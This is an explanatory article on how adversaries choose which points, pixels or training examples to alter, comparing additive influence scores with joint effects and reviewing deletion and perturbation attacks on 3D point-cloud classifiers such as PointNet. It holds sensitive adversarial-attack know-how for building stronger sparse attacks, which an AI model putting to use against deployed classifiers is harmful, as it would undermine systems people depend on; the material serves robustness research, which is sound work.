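# Joint effects between points in adversarial selection, and what per-point influence scores miss

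## Per-point scores, joint effects and the cost of an attack

A classifier is a trained model that assigns each input to one of several categories, such as "ship" or "dog" for a photograph, or "chair" or "lamp" for a scanned object. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input or the training data that makes the classifier give a wrong answer or one the attacker has chosen. Many attacks spread slight changes over the whole input. Sparse attacks alter only a few places, and adversarial selection is the study of how the attacker chooses them.

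A "point" here means one unit that an adversary can select, which may be a 3D point, a pixel or a training example. A 3D point is one position in a point cloud, the list of surface positions that a laser scanner or depth camera records. Tang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More*, attack shapes of 1,024 points each. A pixel is one dot of an image, with red, green and blue values. A training example is one item in the data from which a model learns. An adversary who adds, removes or corrupts training examples sees the result only after someone has trained the model on the altered data.

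A classifier computes a number called a logit for each category and outputs the category with the highest logit. The margin is the correct category's logit minus the highest logit among the other categories, so the classifier is right when the margin is positive. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a paper on attacks that change a few pixels, counts an attack as successful once the margin falls below zero. The loss is the quantity that training minimises, usually the cross-entropy, which grows as the probability of the correct category shrinks. An attacker tries to lower the margin or raise the loss.

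Researchers run such attacks to measure how robust a classifier is. If changing five pixels flips the answer, five changes are enough. If the attack fails, a different choice of five might still have worked. An attack therefore gives only an upper limit on the number of changes a classifier can withstand, and a poor selection rule makes that limit too high.

### Ranking in place of searching

The adversary may fix a number k and look for the k points with the largest effect, or fix the effect and look for the smallest or least visible set that produces it. Testing every possible set is infeasible in both cases. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) count about 10²¹ ways to pick 9 corrupted training examples from 900 candidates, and testing each one means training a language model. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) estimate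 that testing every set of 16 records from a study of 16,500 would take more than 10⁴⁶ years at one second per set.

The usual shortcut, top-k selection, is to score each point by the estimated effect of changing it alone, rank the points once, and take the k highest. Whether this finds the best set depends on how the effects of the chosen points combine.

### The set effect

Suppose the adversary has settled what happens to each point if it is chosen: this pixel turns white, that 3D point moves two millimetres to the left, this example leaves the training set. Let F(S) be the set effect, the measured change in the classifier when all the points in a set S change together, with F = 0 when nothing changes. Then

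F(S) = Σ aᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼ + Σ cᵢⱼₖ + …

where the a terms run over the single points in S, the b terms over the pairs and the c terms over the triples. The coefficients come straight from measurements. The effect of point i alone is aᵢ = F({i}), and the interaction of two points is

bᵢⱼ = F({i, j}) − F({i}) − F({j}),

the effect of changing both minus the sum of their separate effects. A triple's coefficient is whatever remains of its effect after subtracting the singles and pairs inside it. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, prove that every function on sets has exactly one expansion of this kind. So the formula assumes nothing about the classifier. Assumptions enter when someone drops terms, and with n points there are 2ⁿ terms, so someone always does.

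When only the a terms remain, effects are additive and top-k selection is optimal. If a set of k points leaves out a point with a higher a than one of its members, swapping the two raises F, so no set of k points has a higher F than the k points with the highest a. Taking points in descending order of a also reaches any required effect with the fewest points. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, add that the scores need computing only once and can be used for every k. For the same reason, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, list additivity alongside accuracy and speed as a desirable property of an estimate. These advantages make additive scores useful but are not evidence that the true effects are additive.

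A positive interaction is called synergy (also cooperation, complementarity or amplification), and a negative one is called redundancy. Heidari and colleagues construct a clear example of each from training data. If a model can answer a question only after training on all four sources that hold the necessary facts, then adding only one, two or three of them has no effect. Every per-point score is therefore zero, and the whole effect is a single fourth-order term. This is an extreme case of masking, in which a point appears to have no effect until others have also changed. If instead either of two sources is enough, each has an effect of 1 alone, the pair also has an effect of 1, and the interaction is −1.

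Heidari and colleagues also measured how much the extra terms improve predictions. They trained small models from scratch on subsets of 24 groups of data, in a reasoning task designed to contain strong interactions, and predicted the results for subsets they had not yet tried. With 1,024 subsets observed, a predictive model with only single terms had a normalised error of 0.669. Adding pairs reduced the error to 0.348, and a compact model that allows interactions of every order reached 0.071. In a more ordinary setting, fine-tuning the language model Qwen2-7B, single terms explained 58% of the variance, single terms plus pairs 57%, and the compact model 67%. A model with pairs still leaves out higher-order interactions, and the benefit of adding pairs doesn't always make up for having to estimate more coefficients.

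### Where the interaction sits

Most per-point scores rest on derivatives. Write x for the input, δᵢ for the change to point i (three coordinates for a 3D point, three colour values for a pixel), gᵢ for the gradient of the loss L at that point, and H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The second-order Taylor expansion is

L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ Σ gᵢᵀδᵢ + ½ Σ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ,

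with the last sum over pairs i < j. Comparing this with the set effect formula shows which part does what:

aᵢ ≈ gᵢᵀδᵢ + ½ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ and bᵢⱼ ≈ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ.

The diagonal block Hᵢᵢ describes how the loss curves when only point i moves, so it is part of the single effect. The off-diagonal block Hᵢⱼ contains the interaction, which is how moving point j changes the slope at point i. A gradient score leaves out both blocks. For a shape of 1,024 points, the full matrix has 3,072 rows and about 9.4 million entries, so Tang and colleagues test small blocks of it. "Choosing points of a 3D shape with a second-derivative test" describes the procedure.

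The expansion is accurate only for small changes, and sparse attacks often make large ones. An adversary who may change only a few pixels usually changes them all the way to black or white. For a single such change, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* bounds the error of the gradient's prediction by λC/2, where C is the number of colour channels and λ limits how fast the gradient can vary over the pixel's range of values. Because the change has a fixed, large size, this error doesn't shrink as it would for a small step. The gradient is reliable only where the predicted gain is large compared with the curvature.

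For training examples the corresponding score is the influence function, a first-order estimate of how removing or reweighting an example changes the trained model. The derivation has two steps. Let a model with parameters θ minimise the average loss over N examples, let ℓ(zᵢ) be the loss on example zᵢ, and let f be the quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test input. Removing zᵢ shifts the trained parameters by approximately (1/N) H⁻¹∇ℓ(zᵢ), where H now holds the second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to θ rather than to the input. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of f gives the estimated change in f:

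influence of removing zᵢ ≈ (1/N) ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(zᵢ).

The standard way to score a group is to add up these numbers. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) points out that this additivity comes from stopping at first order in both steps, and that the true effect of retraining without the group is not additive. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) observes that the vast majority of methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data are nevertheless additive, some by axiom and some through the first-order approximation.

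### An example with four points

Suppose an attack must lower the margin by at least 5 and has four points to choose from. Changing A or B alone lowers the margin by 3, and changing C or D alone lowers it by 1. A and B are redundant, with an interaction of −3, while C and D are synergistic, with an interaction of +4. All other interactions are zero.

| Set | Sum of single effects | Interactions | Set effect |
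|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| A, C | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C, D | 2 | +4 | 6 |
| A, B, C | 7 | −3 | 4 |
| A, C, D | 5 | +4 | 9 |
| A, B, C, D | 8 | +1 | 9 |

Top-k selection takes A and B first. Their scores sum to 6, but their actual joint effect is 3. Adding C raises the effect to 4, and only the full set of four points reaches the target.

Greedy re-scoring changes the best point, recomputes all the scores, and repeats. It also starts with A or, equivalently, B. Changing the other one would then add nothing, so it picks C or D next, for a total of 4. If it picks C, changing D then adds 5, so three points are enough, with a total of 9.

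The best set is C and D, with an effect of 6. No single point and no other pair reaches 5. If a robustness test used top-k selection, its result would be that this classifier withstands any three changes, when two are enough to break it. Greedy re-scoring fixes the redundancy, because the scores after one step show that B duplicates A, but it doesn't fix the masking. C and D are indistinguishable from two weak points at the start, and by the time their synergy shows, the procedure has already used a change on A.

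Greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible effect for a set of the same size if adding a point never lowers the set effect and each point adds less the more points have already changed (submodularity). Tailor and colleagues replace their original objective to use this classical guarantee. Redundancy is compatible with these conditions, but synergy, such as that between C and D, violates submodularity.

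### Score error and additivity error

The scores in the example were exact, and selection still went wrong. Real scores are estimates, which adds another way to fail. If sᵢ is the score of point i, the total error in predicting a set effect splits into two parts:

F(S) − Σ sᵢ = Σ (aᵢ − sᵢ) + (F(S) − Σ aᵢ).

The sum of the differences aᵢ − sᵢ is score error, which arises when the scores differ from the points' individual effects. The remainder is additivity error, the difference between the set effect and the sum of the individual effects. Muhamed and colleagues, who introduced this distinction, call the two parts precision loss and additivity loss and note that a better influence estimate can reduce precision loss but not additivity loss. The two errors can also cancel. If a gradient had scored A and B at 1.5 each, the predicted effect of the pair would have been 3, the correct value, because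 the score error would have offset the additivity error.

Errors in individual scores and errors from adding effects together need different remedies, so it matters which kind dominates, and published cases include both. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports a case where the scores are inaccurate but adding measured effects works well, at least for two changes at a time. For nine image classifiers, the gradient's prediction for a newly changed pixel correlates at only 0.10 to 0.28 with the true change in the margin. Yet across the models tested, the sum of the measured effects of changing one pixel and restoring another correlates at 0.95 to 1.00 with the effect of doing both.

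Rubinstein and Hopkins found much the same in logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Influence functions underestimated the effect of removing groups of between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. They corrected this by dividing each example's score by 1 − hᵢ, where the leverage hᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the local curvature comes from that example. A leverage of 0.5 doubles the score. The corrected scores are still additive, and their sums closely matched the results of retraining, so most of the error in the group predictions came from adding up errors in the individual scores.

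Huang and colleagues compared procedures for linear regression that distinguish score error from additivity error. One sums first-order scores, another sums the exact effects of removing each point alone, and a greedy one re-scores the remaining points after each removal. Score error is the cause when summing exact effects succeeds but summing first-order scores fails, and additivity error is the cause when both sums fail but re-scoring succeeds. Huang and colleagues constructed plausible data sets for both cases.

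### Interactions depend on the scale

An interaction is a difference between measured effects, so its size, and even its sign, depends on the units of measurement. For example, a two-category classifier might convert the margin m into a probability for the correct category with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Two points each lower the margin by 2, and together they lower it by 4. The table shows these changes for two inputs, with starting margins of 3 and 1.

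| Starting margin | Effect measured as | Either point alone | Both points | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | fall in margin | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | fall in probability | 0.22 | 0.68 | +0.24 |
| 3 | success (0 or 1) | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 | fall in margin | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | fall in probability | 0.46 | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| 1 | success (0 or 1) | 1 | 1 | −1 |

On the probability scale, the same pair of points is synergistic for one input and redundant for the other. This is because the sigmoid is steepest at a margin of zero. When the margin starts far from zero, one change has little effect on the probability until another has brought the margin closer. When it starts near zero, the first change causes most of the possible fall in probability and leaves little for the second. A claim that two points cooperate therefore needs to specify the scale.

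For a single input, the choice of scale cannot change which set is best, because the probability falls whenever the margin falls. But the scale does affect whether adding up per-point scores identifies that set. If effects add on the margin, top-k selection with margin effects is optimal, and the apparent interactions in probability are harmless. This is a good reason to look for a scale on which effects are close to additive before trying to model interactions. Park and colleagues, for instance, attribute the raw logit of a logistic regression rather than its probability.

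The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the attack works. Because it counts each input only as a success or a failure, the set that lowers the average margin most may not be the set that flips the most inputs. Success rates near 0% or 100% can also hide differences between sets. In one of the language-model settings of Muhamed and colleagues, 82% of randomly drawn sets of poisoned examples had a success rate of exactly 0%, although stronger sets could still be distinguished from weaker ones by their loss.

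### What an attack costs

The simplest cost is the number of changed points. It treats a barely moved 3D point and one flung far from the surface alike, so work on 3D shapes adds measures of distance. When every point of the original cloud P has a counterpart in the altered cloud P′, ordinary distances between the two lists of coordinates will do. They fail when the attack adds or deletes points, as the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023) explains, and attackers then turn to two measures based on nearest neighbours. In the form given in *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2021), these are

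Chamfer distance = (1/n) Σ min ‖p′ − p‖²

Hausdorff distance = max min ‖p′ − p‖²

For each altered point p′, the minimum is the squared distance to the nearest original point p. The Chamfer distance averages these squared distances over all n altered points, and the Hausdorff distance takes the largest. Some papers sum the squared distances instead of averaging them, so Chamfer values from different papers may not be comparable.

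The two measures can give very different results for sparse attacks. Suppose one attack moves 10 of 1,024 points by 0.1 each, straight away from the surface, and another moves all 1,024 by 0.01. The Chamfer distances are almost equal, at about 0.0001, but the Hausdorff distances are 0.01 and 0.0001. *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (2019) uses both measures because a few stray points barely change an average. If an attack deletes points, every surviving point coincides with an original point, so both formulas give zero no matter how many points are missing. Also measuring from each original point to the nearest survivor fixes this problem.

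Unlike counts, distances have a gradient that an optimiser can follow. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (2018) reports the number of added points as a result but, for this reason, leaves it out of the objective.

An attack also requires computation, which is measured in different units for pixels and training examples. For pixels, the unit is a forward pass, meaning one run of the classifier on one image. A backward pass, which computes the gradient, counts as two units. The standard test for sparse pixel attacks, an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack, uses the equivalent of up to 70,000 forward passes per image. For poisoned training examples, the unit is a complete round of training and testing, which took Muhamed and colleagues about 3 minutes in their small setting and 40 minutes in the full one.

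Compute limits how much of the set effect formula an adversary can measure. A gradient scores every point of a 1,024-point shape in one forward and one backward pass. Measuring the single effects exactly takes 1,024 forward passes, and three rounds of greedy re-scoring take 3,069. Measuring every pair takes 523,776 forward passes, and about 1.26 billion for a 224 by 224 pixel image.

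## Deleting points from a 3D shape by saliency score

In 2018 and 2019 several research groups studied which points an adversary should delete from a 3D shape. Deletion is simple to study because the attacker has to choose the points but not where to move them. It also happens without an attacker, whenever another object blocks part of a scanner's view. The main target was the network presented in *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016).

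### How PointNet combines its points

A point cloud has no natural order, so a classifier should give the same answer whatever order the points arrive in. PointNet runs one small network, h, on every point separately, turning its three coordinates into K numbers (1,024 in the standard version). Each of the K positions is a channel. For each channel, PointNet keeps only the highest value that any point produces, a step known as max pooling. A final network, γ, turns the K maxima into category scores:

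f(x₁, …, xₙ) = γ(max h(xᵢ)),

with the maximum over all points i, separately for each channel. The full version also aligns the shape beforehand, using a matrix that a smaller network of the same kind computes from the whole cloud.

Removing a point that supplies no maximum doesn't change the output. Qi and colleagues prove that a subset of at most K points, the critical point set, determines the output. They saw this as a source of robustness, and deleting half the points at random lowered accuracy by only 3.8 percentage points. However, an adversary can specifically delete critical points.

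### Why the maximum breaks additivity

Suppose that in one channel the three highest values are 5.0 from point P, 4.9 from point Q and 1.0 from point R.

| Deleted | Remaining maximum | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| P | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| Q | 5.0 | 0 |
| P and Q | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The single effects sum to 0.1, but the set effect is 4.0, so the interaction is +3.9. Q is a masked point because deleting it has no effect until P is deleted. In general, if the three highest values are v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ v₃, deleting the highest point lowers the maximum by v₁ − v₂, deleting only the second-highest does nothing, and deleting both lowers the maximum by v₁ − v₃. The interaction is therefore v₂ − v₃, which is never negative.

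Near-ties like this should be common because h is continuous. Points close together on a surface produce similar values, so the point with the second-largest value in a channel is often a neighbour of the point with the largest. Within a single channel, deleting a point lowers the maximum at least as much after other points have been deleted as before. This is the reverse of submodularity, the condition behind the 63% guarantee for greedy selection. The loss may not follow the same pattern, because one point can supply the maximum in many channels, and a channel can count for or against the correct category in γ. Two deletions can therefore still be redundant.

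### From deletion to a gradient

*Learning Saliency Maps for Adversarial Point-Cloud Generation* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines a point's contribution as the loss without the point minus the loss with it, which is the exact effect of deleting that point alone. A gradient would take less compute, but deletion is all or nothing and has no derivative.

They solved this by moving points to the centre of the cloud instead of deleting them. The points on an object's surface carry its shape, while a point at the centre has almost no influence, so moving a point there should have much the same effect as deleting it. To check this, they made thousands of pairs of shapes, deleting 100 of the 1,024 points in one copy and moving the same 100 to the centre in the other. PointNet gave both copies the same category in more than 95% of pairs.

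The score then takes three steps. The centre x_c is the median of the points' coordinates along each axis, which a few stray points barely affect. One backward pass gives the gradient gᵢ of the loss at each point, and projecting it onto the line from the centre gives the slope of the loss with respect to the distance rᵢ:

∂L/∂rᵢ = gᵢ · (xᵢ − x_c) / rᵢ.

A negative slope means that moving the point inwards raises the loss. Finally, Zheng and colleagues rescale the distance, measuring it as r⁻ᵅ instead of r, which leads to the saliency score

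sᵢ = −(∂L/∂rᵢ) rᵢ¹⁺ᵅ.

They set α = 1, so the score is the inward slope times the squared distance. With α = 0, it would be a linear estimate of how much the loss rises as the point moves to the centre. The extra factor of r favours outlying points. If two points have the same slope but one is twice as far from the centre, the farther one scores four times as high.

Max pooling causes both kinds of error in this score. The gradient passes only through the point that currently sets a channel's maximum, so in the example Q receives no gradient from the channel. P receives the full gradient, although deleting it would lower the channel by only 0.1. The test with pairs of shapes cannot detect these errors because it compared deletion with a completed move, whereas the gradient describes only the start of the move.

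Zheng and colleagues note that scoring the points only once ignores "point dependencies". Their main attack therefore deletes the five highest-scoring points, recomputes the centre and all the scores, and repeats. Deleting 200 points takes 40 rounds, or about as much compute as 120 forward passes. The attack re-scores greedily between batches but still uses top-k selection within each batch.

### Results on three classifiers

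Zheng and colleagues attacked PointNet and two of its successors, PointNet++ and DGCNN. PointNet++ applies PointNet repeatedly to small regions and then to groups of regions. DGCNN links each point to its nearest neighbours and computes features from the links. In both successors, a point's features depend on the points around it, so deleting a point can also change its neighbours' features. They tested the attacks on 3D-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in point-cloud form, and ModelNet40, a standard set of computer-designed objects in 40 categories.

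The table gives accuracy in percent after deleting 200 of 1,024 points. Any range given for random deletion covers every number of deletions from 0 to 200.

| Classifier | Data | Random | Critical subset | Saliency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 3D-MNIST | 94.8 | 80.0 | 49.2 |
| PointNet | ModelNet40 | 87.7 | 58.1 | 44.3 |
| PointNet++ | 3D-MNIST | 95–96 | – | 59.5 |
| PointNet++ | ModelNet40 | 88–90 | – | 58.5 |
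| DGCNN | 3D-MNIST | 96–97 | – | 76.4 |
| DGCNN | ModelNet40 | 89–91 | – | 64.2 |

The critical-subset attack works only on PointNet. It counts the channels in which each point holds the maximum, deletes the points with the highest counts, and counts again. Zheng and colleagues also tried counting only once and deleting critical points at random, but repeated counting worked better than either. Unlike the gradient, the count does not include what each channel contributes to the correct category.

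Deleting 600 points by saliency score brought PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 close to zero, while deleting 600 at random left it above 80%. DGCNN withstood the saliency attack best, and Zheng and colleagues conjecture that its local features make up for a missing point. However, the attack may just be worse at finding the sets of points whose loss hurts DGCNN most, and accuracies from a single selection rule can't show which explanation is right.

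Deleting the lowest-scoring points instead raised PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 to 91.4%. Computing the score requires the correct label, so this can't be used to clean up shapes whose class is unknown. The improvement may also be unreliable. When Tang and colleagues re-ran these attacks as baselines in 2025, deleting 200 low-scoring points from a ModelNet40 shape made PointNet misclassify it 57.8% of the time, almost as often as deleting 200 high-scoring points (60.5%).

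### Scoring once or many times

The most direct evidence on re-scoring comes from Zheng and colleagues, who tested PointNet on ModelNet40. For the same number of deletions, the iterative attack caused more misclassifications than scoring once. They graph the result but don't state the size of the gap.

Liu, Yu and Su (2019) used one-shot deletion as a defence in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*. They assumed that points an attacker had moved would have large gradients, so they deleted the 100 points with the largest gradients before classifying a shape. On shapes that nobody had attacked, this caused PointNet to make errors in only 0.7% of cases. Runner-up points taking over from the deleted ones would explain why there were so few errors. But the comparison with Zheng and colleagues doesn't isolate the effect of re-scoring, because Liu and colleagues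 used 16 easily distinguished categories and scored points by the size of the gradient, not by whether moving the point inwards would raise the loss.

In *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019) recomputed the scores after each point was deleted. For each channel, they multiplied the gap between the two largest values by the gradient of the correct category's output with respect to that channel, then added the product to the score of the point holding the maximum. In the example, P is credited with a fall of 0.1, which is exactly the fall that deleting it causes in that channel.

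The more accurate score did not produce a stronger attack. With it, PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 fell from 89.2% to 78.9% after 40 deletions, 69.3% after 100 and 67.6% after 200. Zheng and colleagues lowered accuracy to 44.3% with 200 deletions, while re-scoring less often. Part of the difference may arise because the two groups trained their own networks. Max pooling may also contribute. Where several neighbouring points have nearly equal values, every gap is small, so an attack that scores gaps correctly deletes points elsewhere. The saliency score overrates the leading point, which can lead the attack to start deleting the cluster, and the large fall comes once the whole cluster is gone. The error in the saliency score would then partly offset the additivity error. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation directly.

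### Occluding critical points

In *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019) looked for the smallest number of deletions that changes the network's answer. They defined a point as critical if removing it alone changes the pooled features. In shapes of 2,048 points, they found roughly 450 to 500 critical points, about a quarter of the total.

Their algorithm ranks the critical points and goes through them in order, deleting each one unless this would raise the classifier's confidence in the correct category. It then recomputes the critical set and repeats until the classifier makes a mistake. Finally, it tries restoring each deleted point, and leaves the point in if the shape is still misclassified. This step reverses early deletions that later ones have made unnecessary, which a purely greedy method would keep.

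Each test used 200 shapes, and the algorithm ran for at most 5 seconds per shape on ModelNet40. PointNet's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 17.9% when the algorithm deleted a quarter of the points, and to 79.4% when a quarter were deleted at random. With half the points deleted, accuracy was 4.1% using the algorithm and 78.2% using random deletion. VoxNet, a classifier that divides space into small cubes, fell from 76.1% to zero after losing at most 6.5% of its input. In one example, deleting 32 of 2,048 points made PointNet classify a person in a winter coat as a plant.

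PointNet still classified some shapes correctly after a quarter of their points were deleted, which is about as many as the original critical set contains. Wicker and Kwiatkowska explain that each removal lets a new point become critical. Q becomes critical when P is removed, so an attack that used only the original list of critical points would miss Q.

They also argue that the algorithm would find the smallest successful deletion if it had time to try every order of the critical points. This guarantee can fail because of how critical points are defined. If P and Q both had a value of 5.0, removing either alone would change nothing, so neither would count as critical and no order would include them. A version for attackers who can see only the classifier's output has the same problem, because it finds critical points by deleting points one at a time.

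### What re-scoring repairs and what it cannot

Re-scoring works when the first point's score is high enough for the attack to delete it. Once P is deleted, Q holds the maximum, and its new score shows that deleting it would lower the channel by 3.9. Re-scoring also corrects for redundancy, as it did for A and B in the earlier four-point example.

Greedy re-scoring fails when the first deletion needed has little effect by itself, as with the masked pair C and D in that example. Suppose the attacker may delete two points, and besides P and Q there are two points, U and V, whose deletions each lower a different channel by 1. If all channels count equally, greedy re-scoring deletes U and then V, for a total reduction of 2, although deleting P and Q would give 4.0. Smaller batches don't help, because P still scores 0.1 and Q still scores 0 after U is deleted. Greedy removal of training examples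 can fail in the same way, as "Removing training points from a linear regression" describes.

A larger budget can hide this problem but doesn't solve it. With four deletions, the attack would remove U, V, P and Q and reach a total of 6, so a masked pair often makes the attack seem to need more deletions than it does. With an exact tie, P and Q would both score zero, and the attack could reach them only by chance or after running out of points with positive scores.

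### Later use and criticism

Saliency deletion became a standard robustness test. Naderi, Dinesh and colleagues (2022), in *No-Box Attacks on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, describe the versions that delete 100 and 200 points (Drop100 and Drop200) as among the hardest attacks to defend against. They re-scored the points after every 10 deletions and found that, on an aeroplane, the chosen points clustered on the tail, wings and tips for all three classifiers. They could also predict more than half of the 200 chosen points from geometry, without access to the classifier. One of their predictors was distance from the centre, which the saliency score already includes as a squared factor, so some of this agreement comes from the formula rather than the classifiers.

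Tan and Kotthaus (2021), in *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, criticised both ways of choosing points. A point that supplies a maximum in the pooling step may not matter to the output, because several layers follow. Raw gradients can saturate, falling close to zero even though a larger change would alter the output. Either way, an attack may include points that don't matter and omit ones that do. Tan and Kotthaus instead scored points by averaging gradients along a path to the actual input, and fooled PointNet on 98.7% of ModelNet40 shapes by moving a single point, usually a long way.

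Deleting a point can only lower a channel's maximum to the next-highest value, while moving a point can also set new maxima in other channels. The points that suit one attack may not suit the other, but the two choices overlap. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020), which selects and moves points in a single optimisation, reports that about half of its chosen points were PointNet's critical points, and about 80% were either critical or among the five nearest neighbours of a critical point.

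## Optimising which points to move and how far at the same time

An attacker who moves points must choose which ones to move and how far, and the two choices depend on each other. Moving one point a given distance may change the classification when moving another point just as far would not, and both effects may change once a third point has moved. Several groups have therefore stopped scoring points separately. They run the classifier on shapes in which many points have already moved, so joint effects influence the choice even though nobody measures them.

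### A penalty on the number of moved points

Kim, Hua and colleagues posted *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* in 2020 and presented it at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in 2021. They give each point a switch aᵢ, which is 1 if the point moves and 0 if it stays, and a displacement eᵢ, so the point ends up at pᵢ + aᵢeᵢ. The attacker looks for the switches and displacements that

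minimise λ₁‖a‖₀ + λ₂D(P, P′), provided that the classifier gets P′ wrong.

Here ‖a‖₀ is the number of switches set to 1, D is a distance between the original and altered shapes, such as the Chamfer distance, and the weights λ set how much each term matters.

For 1,024 points, the switches have about 10³⁰⁸ possible settings. Kim and colleagues replace this discrete choice with a smooth one. Each switch may take any value from 0 to 1, and the sum of the switches replaces the count. The condition that the classifier must be wrong becomes a third term, h, which equals the margin while the margin is positive and zero afterwards:

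minimise λ₁Σaᵢ + λ₂D(P, P′) + λ₃h(P′).

An optimiser can now follow the gradient and adjust the switches and displacements together. While the classifier is still right, the gradient of h is largest for the changes that lower the margin fastest. Once the classifier is wrong, h is flat, and the other two terms shrink the changes until the margin turns positive again. The sum of the switches has the same gradient for each switch, however small the switch is, so the switches for weak points go to zero. The gradient of a penalty on the squares would shrink near zero, leaving many points slightly moved. Finally, switches above 0.5 are set to 1 and the rest to 0.

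### How the interactions enter

After several points have moved, the slope of the loss at point i is no longer gᵢ. To second order, it is

gᵢ + Hᵢᵢδᵢ + Σ Hᵢⱼδⱼ,

where the sum runs over all the other moved points. A ranking made at the start uses only gᵢ. The optimiser recomputes the gradient on the altered shape at every step, so it follows the whole expression, including the interactions, without computing a Hessian. Tang and colleagues write that sparse attacks of this kind generally assume independent points, but nothing in this objective requires independence. What it lacks is any means of looking for synergy that the current gradient doesn't show.

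The earlier four-point example shows both the strength and the weakness. The attack must lower the margin by 5. A and B each lower it by 3 but duplicate each other's effect, while C and D each lower it by 1 alone and by 6 together. Suppose the displacements are fixed, each interaction grows with the product of the two switches, and the penalty for a full unit of any switch equals 2 units of margin.

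If all the switches start at 0, the slope is 3 for A and B and 1 for C and D. A and B rise, but C and D stay at 0 because their slope is less than the penalty for raising a switch. A and B stop at one third, where their redundancy has reduced their slopes to 2. The attack lowers the margin by 1.67 and fails. If all the switches start at 0.5, the slope is instead 1.5 for A and B and 3 for C and D. A and B fall to 0, while C and D rise to about 0.9. Rounding these values selects C and D, the best set, which top-k selection and greedy re-scoring both missed.

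The choice of initial switches also affects the result. Kim and colleagues tried three choices against PointNet on ScanObjectNN, a set of real indoor scans. Switching on only the critical points led to an average of 29 moved points and a success rate of 88.0%. A random start led to 37 points and 90.2%, and switching on every point led to 60 points and 91.1%. Because changing only the start reduced the average from 60 points to 29, the optimiser does not always find the smallest possible set, and "minimal" here means the smallest set it found.

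The relaxed objective contributes to this dependence. Halving a point's switch and doubling its displacement leaves the altered shape unchanged but halves that point's share of the first penalty. The sum of the switches is therefore a reliable substitute for the count only if the optimiser doesn't lower the penalty this way, which depends on where it starts and how many steps it takes.

### Thirty-six points against four hundred

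Kim and colleagues compared their attack with several simpler ways of choosing points. These are the results for PointNet on ModelNet40, with both distances in units of 10⁻⁴.

| How the attack chooses points | Points moved | Success rate (%) | Chamfer | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly with the displacements | 36 | 89.4 | 1.55 | 188 |
| No penalty on the number | 967 | 85.9 | 1.77 | 238 |
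| Highest saliency scores | 424 | 58.4 | 7.52 | 25 |
| Lowest saliency scores | 358 | 56.0 | 6.47 | 25 |
| At random | 413 | 55.6 | 7.47 | 25 |

The saliency and random baselines used roughly ten times as many points and still succeeded less often. Kim and colleagues took the saliency ranking from Zheng and colleagues' deletion attack but moved the chosen points instead of removing them, so this comparison doesn't test saliency deletion itself. The ranking estimates the effect of removing a point, and it apparently helped little with small movements, since choosing the highest-scoring points, the lowest-scoring points or random points gave similar results.

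A comparison with real deletion would also be uneven, because deletion is a change of fixed size, whereas a moved point has a direction and a distance to optimise. Equal numbers of points would therefore not mean equal amounts of change.

The largest movement in the table is also about 7.5 times as large for the joint attack as for the baselines, and an attack that moves points further can need fewer of them. Arya, Naderi and Kasaei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack by Limited Point Cloud Surface Modifications*, measured this trade-off by adding points to a shape under strict limits on their number and their distance from the surface. With 25 added points, doubling the permitted distance raised the success rate against PointNet from 36.5% to 88.5%. Quadrupling the number of points at the original distance raised it only to 77.6%. Some of the tenfold reduction in points may therefore come from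 larger movements rather than a better choice of points, although the joint attack's Chamfer distance was also almost five times smaller.

The row for *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* is a fairer comparison. Its attack also optimises displacements over the whole shape, but with no penalty on the number of points moved. It moved 967 points, while the attack with the penalty moved 36. The two had similar distances and success rates, so most of the 967 movements were evidently unnecessary.

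Other classifiers were harder to fool. On ModelNet40, the joint attack moved an average of 59 points for PointNet++ and succeeded on 88.8% of shapes, but for DGCNN it moved an average of 107 points and succeeded on 62.2%. Robustness results that include the 107 should also include the success rate, because the optimiser found no successful set of points for more than a third of the shapes.

### Points that get in each other's way

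Kim and colleagues also used the penalty to add points instead of moving them. They started with copies of existing points, which don't change PointNet's output because a duplicate cannot raise any maximum, and optimised which copies to keep and where to put them. On ModelNet40, this took 38 points and succeeded on 89.0% of shapes, almost the same as moving points. Since the original points stay in place, the attack must work mainly by raising maxima, which suggests that lowering them isn't essential to the moving attack either.

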